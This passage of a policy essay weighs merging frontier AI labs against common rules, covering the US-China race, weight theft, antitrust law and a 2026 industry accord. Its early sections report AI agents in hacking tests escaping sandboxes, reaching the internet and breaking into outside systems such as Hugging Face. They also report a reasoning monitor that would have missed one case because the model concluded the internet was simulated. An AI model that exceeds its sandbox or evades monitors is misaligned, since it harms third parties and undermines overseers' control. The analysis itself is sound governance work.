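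The Irregular cases are good evidence that the labs can all depend on one supplier's faulty work, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, which might come from the models themselves. Merging the labs would not have corrected the supplier's mistake. Hiring different firms to build the tests might have limited the mistake to one or two labs, but a single project could hire different firms just as separate labs could.

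### How the labs found out

None of the four labs appears to have noticed the open connection until late July, although the earliest case that Anthropic later found dates from January. By then at least four security teams had missed it, as had Irregular's own staff, which counts against the idea that more labs automatically means more chances of catching a mistake. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack then started a chain of discoveries:

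| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins checking its own tests in response and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a break-in during its tests of OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other labs to check |
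| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its own case, and Meta's becomes public the same week |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents after a newspaper reports them |

OpenAI's openness therefore led a rival to look, and apparently helped OpenAI as well. This is the kind of best-shot benefit that defenders of competition hope for. But the other labs heard about their cases from their shared supplier, and a merged lab might have found all of them in one search. OpenAI was also looking without prompting from Anthropic. Sources cited in Aaj News' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* said the company had widened its investigation shortly before Anthropic published, and had found some limited escapes that probably stayed inside its own network.

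The public might have learned less from a merged lab. Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular's warning and confirmed its incidents only after the press had learned of them. Outsiders also pressed OpenAI for more detail than its first account gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, asking the company to share far more so that others could learn from the attack. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

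Competition can also distort what labs disclose. In July Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and judged its own closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgement, after its researchers concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The researchers also found that one of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. OpenAI is investing heavily in the same kind of monitoring, so this is an example of one lab finding a flaw in a shared method and telling the others.

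### Deciding when to stop

Labs can also make misjudgements, such as continuing to train a model they should shut down. If several labs can each go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that each lab's leadership has an independent 20% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe, in either direction:

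| Who decides | A dangerous model goes ahead | Everyone holds back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One leadership | 20% | 20% |
| Three labs, each able to go ahead alone | 49% | 1% |
| A majority of three independent judges | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent judges, each with a veto | 1% | 49% |

Separate labs are much more likely than a merged project to go ahead with something dangerous, and much less likely to withhold something useful. Going ahead wrongly is the worse error if the damage is permanent, because a lab that withholds a safe model can release it a year later but can't undo a catastrophe. This favours a single leadership for the most dangerous decisions and several labs for ordinary products, where mistakes can usually be corrected.

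A single leadership can still decide badly because it doesn't know what its own staff have seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed the software server in early July, the managers in charge of the response didn't grasp what that meant. They had the server rebuilt and resumed the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. A merged lab would have more teams whose warnings could fail to reach the people deciding whether to stop.

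The last two rows of the table show that a single project could do better with several judges than with a single boss, but only if the judges were independent. Judges who read the same test results and answer to the same director would often make the same mistake. Separate labs aren't fully independent either, because some have clauses that let them relax their safeguards after a rival's release, so one lab's misjudgement can spread to others.

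A common rule could also subject separate labs to vetoes by requiring outside inspectors to approve the most dangerous training runs. But by the table's numbers, three inspectors with a veto each would also block about half of the safe models, and the labs would push hard to weaken the rule.

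## Strategic analysis: China's response and the theft of models

Neither American inspectors nor a merger of American labs would constrain labs in China. Ending the race among American labs might ease the race with China by giving the United States a long enough lead that it could slow down, but it might also alarm China and make that race worse. Nearly everyone who writes on the question reasons from incentives, because there is little direct evidence of what China's leaders intend.

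### How a merger could buy time

The argument that a merger would calm the race starts from the claim that it would speed up American work. Forethought explains that a longer lead leaves the United States with less need to race and more time to pause later, when AI is at its most dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, in which the country could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a national project unacceptably dangerous, but they too think bringing the developers together could extend the lead.

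Suppose the American labs are 12 months away from some very dangerous level of capability, and the Chinese labs work at the same pace but are seven months behind. If three equal American labs merge and work 1.7 times as fast, as in the earlier example of pooled compute, the lead changes like this:

| | US arrives after | China arrives after | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 12 months | 19 months | 7 months |
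| Only the US labs merge | 7 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| Only the US labs merge, and lose six months reorganising | 13 months | 19 months | 6 months |
| Both countries' labs merge and work 1.7 times as fast | 7 months | 11 months | 4 months |

A 12-month lead would be valuable, since a year's delay removes more than a third of the risk in Gan's main case. But the United States has seven of those months without a merger, and the labs can't use them, mainly because each fears the others. A common rule would let them use those months, so the merger itself would add only five more.

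The merged project could easily lose those five months. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive, and if this delayed it by more than five months, the lead in the example would be shorter than before the merger. If China merged its labs too, the lead would fall to four months, because both countries would get through the same work faster.

### The American lead in 2026

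Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have made every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a rough guide to their position too.

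Gaps in test scores look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures shouldn't be read as a single trend, and none of them measures how long China would need to catch up. Even estimates in months depend on the method. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, labs release models only every few weeks or months, so an analyst has to either compare a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it, or fit curves to both countries'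 results.

By late November the gap may have been widening again. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) describes two causes: new American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A fair estimate of the lead seems to be four to nine months.

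For anyone who wants to slow AI development, America's current lead over China matters less than the lead that would remain during a slowdown. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those it develops itself and those it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If half of China's pace came from American sources and the United States could cut them off, a seven-month lead would last for 14 months of an American pause.

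The United States can try to do this without merging its labs. In the example above, slowing the Chinese labs by about a fifth would lengthen the lead as much as merging the American ones. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls for this reason, though they would also hold back its competitors (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Cutting off distillation completely will be difficult. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that methods of using American models' output are becoming more sophisticated (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*).

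### Whether China would merge its labs too

AI development is much more dispersed in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three companies at the American frontier with dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on one AI model marketplace.

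China might therefore gain more from merging than the United States would. Under the square-root assumption behind the 1.7 figure, a merger of ten equal labs would work 3.2 times as fast as each lab alone. In the example, China would then arrive after six months, a month before the merged American project. Chinese labs are far from equal, so the gain would be smaller. Merging dozens of fierce competitors would also be harder than merging three, but the Chinese government would probably meet less resistance from courts and shareholders.

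Gul sees the dispersal of China's AI work across many companies as a strength, because China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed badly. If a merged American project chose the wrong approach, it would have no domestic rival to take over, while China would still have many competing companies.

So far China's government has not consolidated its labs, even though an American commission called for a Manhattan-style programme in 2024. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes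 that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.

An American merger might change their minds, because it would be expensive, public and hard to explain except by a belief that superintelligence was close. This seems to me the strongest objection to the lead-time argument, but it is a guess about how a secretive government would interpret a foreign government's actions, and China could already be preparing its own project.

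### Whether a merged project would pause

A longer lead over China improves safety only if someone is willing to use it to slow down. In September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). He was talking about an industry of separate companies, so a merger would not create this attitude. But a government that had merged the labs to beat China would find it even harder to tell voters that the project was going to pause.

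Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism of Aschenbrenner, who assumed that the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

Barnett and Scher point out, however, that a halt would be simpler to arrange with fewer developers. The president could stop a merged project with one order, and China would have only one organisation to inspect. The project would be more likely to pause if Congress had set it up to prevent an accident, with a duty to stop under stated conditions, than if Congress had set it up to win.

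### War and sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who favour racing assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project before it was finished.

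Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. The same assumptions make the other dangers worse. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

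They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

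The conclusion depends on the assumption that a country gains little by racing alone. If leaders valued that outcome at 12 instead of 2, they would race whatever the other side did. Bessent's remark suggests that at least some American officials think winning is worth a great deal.

Most of this argument applies equally to several American labs racing at full speed, but two parts depend more on there being a single project. Extreme security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in one attack, and fewer people would control the result.

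In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come closer to criticising a merger. They consider a crash project in which the United States tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence from a remote desert compound. Satellites would spot the compound, and rivals would have a reason to strike before the project succeeded. Their broader theory, mutual assured AI malfunction, is that great powers will deter each other from seeking such a monopoly by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the theory against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

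The broader theory covers any threatening project, merged or not. A merged project could keep using the labs' existing data centres instead of building the desert compound, and separate companies also build sites that satellites can see. A merger might matter more for how threatening the work looks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity, and a government programme named after the Manhattan Project looks less harmless than companies selling chatbots.

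Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put rough numbers on the theory:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that, if so, it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI down. They also imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. A merger could plausibly raise that figure by alarming China and by tying the president's prestige to the project. But Delaney's numbers are one analyst's judgement, and he gives serious reasons to doubt each step. For example, China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up quickly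 enough without attacking.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high with a US national project and medium if the government mostly leaves the companies alone. But in their national project scenario, the US tries to gain control over AI development worldwide, and it might do so by backing one company instead of merging them all. The rating is therefore better evidence against seeking dominance than against merging the labs.

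### Stealing the weights

Anyone who stole the weights of the best American model could quickly erase much of the US lead. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection.

If three labs each had an independent 20% chance of having their best model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. Since the leading models are close in ability, one theft would give China most of what it wanted. A merged project as secure as one of the old labs would have a 20% chance of theft, so merging would reduce the risk unless it made the project nearly two and a half times as likely to suffer a theft as a single lab.

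A single project would hold the world's most valuable model and every former lab's research secrets, so China would probably attack it sooner and with more effort. Forethought also notes that some of the risk of theft grows with the number of people and buildings, regardless of how many organisations there are. If the project hired many more people than the former labs had in total, it could give spies more openings than those labs did.

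The Manhattan Project had tight security and a single management, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Katzke and Futerman warn that stricter precautions, such as intense surveillance and isolated computers, could deter the researchers a merged AI project would most need.

Binding security standards could protect separate labs too. In the example, a standard would have to cut each lab's annual risk from 20% to about 7% to match the merged project's 20%. That would be difficult, and Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that the labs guarded their research secrets poorly. But the government could offer the labs some of the same protection it would give its own project, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply if they couldn't release models otherwise. If a merger also attracted more attacks, raising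 the merged project's risk to 35%, each separate lab would need to cut its risk only to about 13%.

Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the strongest motive to steal them and the skill to attack a well-defended target. This would help if the main worry is terrorists using a model to design weapons, but it would do less to protect the American lead.

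Very good security could make sabotage more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that China has more reason to attack if it can't keep pace by stealing American work. Delaney therefore suggests that people who want deterrence to work might stop short of the highest level of security, so that each country can see what the other is doing. Separate labs under a strict security standard would face the same dilemma as a merged project.

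## Legal analysis: what rivals may do together

The leading labs probably couldn't merge on their own, because antitrust officials would have an easy case against it, though Congress could allow it. The labs have much more freedom to cooperate on safety while staying separate, but courts are most suspicious of agreements to slow down, which are the kind of cooperation that supporters of a merger want most.

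### A merger under the Clayton Act

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 law, bars one company from acquiring another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". It covers joint ventures as well as purchases. Companies planning a large deal must notify the Justice Department and the FTC in advance, and either agency can ask a judge to block it. Because of the word "may", the agency has to prove only that harm is reasonably likely.

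The first step is to define the market. Officials imagine that one company controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. A software company that relies on the best coding model might well pay 5% more rather than move to a model several months behind, but someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails might switch. A court could therefore find a narrow market for frontier models sold to businesses within a broader market for AI models. Harm in either market is enough to make the merger illegal. Officials could also examine the market for AI researchers, where the labs compete as employers.

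The second step is to measure concentration. Economists square each company's percentage market share and add the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of tiny firms. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a merger is presumed unlawful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The guidelines don't bind judges, but the 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a merger between two Philadelphia banks.

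Suppose that in the narrow market OpenAI and Anthropic each have 30%, Google has 20%, Meta and xAI have 5% each, and ten small firms have 1% each. In the broad market, the five labs have half those shares and 55 small firms have 1% each. These shares are invented, but they show how the test works:

| Labs that merge | Combined share, narrow market | Index, narrow market | Combined share, broad market | Index, broad market |
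|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,260 | – | 618 |
| Meta and xAI | 10% | 2,310 | 5% | 630 |
| Anthropic and Google | 50% | 3,460 | 25% | 918 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 80% | 6,460 | 40% | 1,668 |
| All five | 90% | 8,110 | 45% | 2,080 |

Meta and xAI could merge without triggering the presumption in either market. Whether a merger of Anthropic and Google would trigger it depends on which market the judge accepts. A merger of the three leaders would trigger it in both. Even in the broader market, where the index stays below 1,800, their combined share of 40% exceeds the 30% limit. The labs' lawyers could therefore avoid the presumption for a full merger only by arguing for a market broad enough to bring the labs' combined share down to 30% or less.

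In the third step, the labs could defend the merger by arguing that one of them was about to fail, but they would have to show that it couldn't reorganise in bankruptcy and had no buyer whose purchase would harm competition less. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each in 2026, so neither would qualify. xAI came closer to qualifying in early 2026, but SpaceX, which wasn't a competitor, was willing to buy it.

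The labs could also argue that new competitors would soon replace the ones that had merged, and xAI's rapid rise after its founding in 2023 is some evidence for this. But if the labs want to merge to end a race, this argument undermines their reason for merging, because new competitors would restart the race.

A third defence is that the merger would save money. Judges count only savings that the companies can verify, that they could not achieve without merging, and that would reach customers. Sharing one training run would save billions, but a monopolist would probably keep the savings. Courts have very rarely accepted this defence for a merger that would otherwise be unlawful, and never for one close to a monopoly.

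The labs' main argument would be that merging makes AI safer, and it would probably fail in court. In the Philadelphia case, the Supreme Court refused to save a harmful merger "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". A 1978 case is an even closer precedent. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, much as the labs would argue that competition leads to dangerous AI. The Court rejected the engineers' argument without deciding whether it was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

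Federal officials might decide not to sue, as the FTC did when the Pentagon supported the merger that created United Launch Alliance, but state attorneys general and customers could still bring their own cases. A group of states sued in 2019 to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, and continued after the Justice Department agreed to the deal. They lost, but that merger left three large mobile networks, while this one would combine the rival labs into a single project.

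### What Congress and the president could change

Congress could exempt a merger of AI labs from antitrust law by passing a short law, as it did in 1966 for the two professional football leagues. It could also order a merger, as it did in the 1970s when it moved the lines of several bankrupt railways in the north-east into a new company, Conrail.

The president has less power to do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. The act still lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials and facilities. An administration might try to use these powers to move chips from several labs to one, but the act does not provide for merging companies,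 and the labs would sue.

A less famous but more useful part of the Defense Production Act, section 708, lets companies make voluntary agreements with each other, under government supervision, to meet a threat to national defence. A company later sued under the antitrust laws can defend itself by showing that it acted within the agreement. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose. Officials take part in the drafting meetings and keep a full transcript. Each agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed. Section 708 is permanent, whereas Congress has to keep renewing most of the act.

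The government has used Section 708 agreements to arrange shipping for the military and, in 2020, to distribute medical supplies during the pandemic. Those agreements were meant to deliver supplies, so an agreement to slow AI development would be a new use for a law about production. The administration would have to argue that uncontrolled AI threatens national defence. That is plausible after the incidents of 2026, but a court might disagree. Section 708 also covers only what companies do under an agreement, not one company buying another, so it suits a common rule better than a merger.

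A government that bought the labs and ran them as a public agency would largely avoid antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service can't be sued under antitrust law because it is part of the government. But buying the labs would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which normally means what a willing buyer would have paid. Trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights and research methods too. After the army took over a laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court made the government pay for the laundry's customer relationships as well as its machines.

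*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that, at the end of September 2026, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. At those prices, buying the two labs would cost about two thirds of the federal government's annual revenue, not counting any payment to Google. Congress could pay in shares of the merged project, as it did with Conrail, but owners could still sue for cash to cover any shortfall. In Conrail's case, the government eventually paid about $2.1 billion to settle with the largest of the bankrupt railways. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the labs without payment would need a constitutional amendment or a very unusual Supreme Court ruling.

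The government usually owes a company no compensation when it only regulates a dangerous activity, even if the rules make the company less valuable. A licence requirement or a limit on training speed would therefore cost taxpayers far less than a takeover.

### Cooperation without a merger

Labs that stay separate have to comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses to a private plaintiff pays three times the damage it caused, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

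Felstead finds that most safety cooperation carries little legal risk. Labs can probably test each other's models, share incident reports and jointly build models for evaluation. If anyone sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the arrangement. The main danger is that labs will exchange commercially sensitive information while cooperating. A lab that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn when it will go on sale, and rivals who know each other's release dates can stop competing on timing. Labs would also be in legal trouble if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing, or agreed that one would take business customers and the other consumers.

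An agreement to pause is much riskier, because for a lab, pausing means producing less. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which every lab stops work on similar models when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on why the other labs stop:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
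- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it as a limit on output without hearing the safety case.
- If each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure elsewhere, the effect is similar. Objective tests and an independent auditor would give the labs a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

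OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that was close to AGI has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would have to agree to be helped, and the two companies would then have an agreement between competitors to stop competing.

Labs can reduce their antitrust risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 because it feared antitrust suits were holding back American research. Companies that sign a contract for a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason. If they also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times as much. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that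 are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

Official guidance could also help. Guidelines from 2000 described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent projects could take its place. A joint project by two of five frontier labs might have qualified, but one by all five could not. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were writing new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts, and several of them wanted the safety zones back.

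### The waiver dispute

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the labs to coordinate on pace. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI could begin giving the public confidence in its safety without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

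Altman and Amodei disagreed less than it seemed. Altman is probably right that the labs can share test results and draft common standards now. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. Amodei is right that agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI is different. But the agencies could not fully protect him by themselves, because their promise not to sue would not stop anyone else from suing.

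Within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name after the merger with SpaceX) in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the statement that staff at several labs signed in July. They object only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) adds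 that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

The case looks weak based on what is public. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, not just to competitors behaving alike. Amodei was asking for permission to make an agreement, which suggests he didn't think he had one. The July statement asked the government to act, and the courts protect companies and their staff when they lobby for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition.

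The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers were harmed. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule move compute from research to serving customers, so subscribers might get more usage but less advanced models. Gan does not claim that this would leave them better off.

Still, the labs have reason to be careful about what they say in public. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe its terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC treated the offer itself as unfair competition. A chief executive who announces exactly how much his lab will slow down if two named competitors do the same takes a similar risk, though safety is a more respectable motive than higher prices.

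Officials have shown little sympathy for a waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration's term "moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and suggested ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

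In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel, which includes former senior officials from seven administrations, how the law should treat an agreement between labs to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out. Another said that weighing safety against lost competition might be unlawful under the engineers' case and would invite officials to weigh whatever other social goals were in fashion. A third preferred regulation in advance, saying the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The Chamber chose the panel and gave no count of its answers, so the survey is a guide to the range of expert opinion but can't show how common each view is among experts.

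The engineers' case is the strongest reason to doubt that guidance would be enough. Officials can explain how they would treat joint testing, but they can't overrule the Supreme Court on whether safety excuses a limit on output. The labs would need a law or an agreement under section 708 to pause together.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control:

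1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

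The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that the measures might later become law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, as Basu reports.

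The fourth layer could be valuable because it lets the board hear about problems that executives ignore. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. But each company chooses its own auditor and need not publish the results. Better audits might also lead labs to speed up somewhat. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the labs race harder and lose 26 to 34% of the safety gained.

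The regular meetings carry some legal risk of their own, and the president's signature does not remove it. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, even though the companies said federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it. Only a procedure set out by Congress could have protected them. The six companies should be safe if they discuss only testing methods and security, but discussing when to release their next models would give the subscribers' lawyers a much better case.

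### How far a common rule could replace a merger

Congress could achieve much of what a merger is meant to achieve by passing a law that binds separate labs. The law could limit the pace of development, which in Gan's model is as safe as having a single lab, and no lab would break antitrust law by obeying it. It could also set minimum standards for security and testing. Labs can already lawfully pool much of their safety research, and Congress could protect more of this pooling. In 2015, it let companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without fear of antitrust suits. Felstead favours a draft bill that would do the same for information about the risks of frontier models.

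Some benefits of a merger are harder to get by law. If Congress forced a lab to give its secret methods to competitors, the lab could claim compensation. The labs could share chips for safety research, but if they pooled most of their computing power, they would effectively have merged. A law would also leave several labs in place, each of which could have an accident or have its weights stolen.

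How well the rest works would depend on enforcement. A fine would have to exceed the gain from winning, which may be impossible if that gain is lasting dominance, so the regulator would need the power to stop a training run before it finished. Inspectors would have to work inside the labs. Amodei points to a precedent in banking, and federal inspectors are also stationed at nuclear power plants. Congress would have to grant these powers explicitly, because since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. It would also have to let the regulator change the limits quickly, since a threshold written into a statute could be out of date within months.

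A limit on the pace of AI development would require, among other things, transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers at frontier labs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, has provisions on all three.

Passing such a law would be difficult, but a forced merger would also need an act of Congress and trillions of dollars in compensation. A voluntary merger would need no new law if nobody challenged it, but the leading labs would have to persuade officials, 50 state attorneys general and probably a judge to accept a near-monopoly. The fastest lawful route to a shared speed limit is probably an agreement under section 708, which the president could approve without Congress. It would bind only the labs that chose to join and would require a president who wanted them to slow down.
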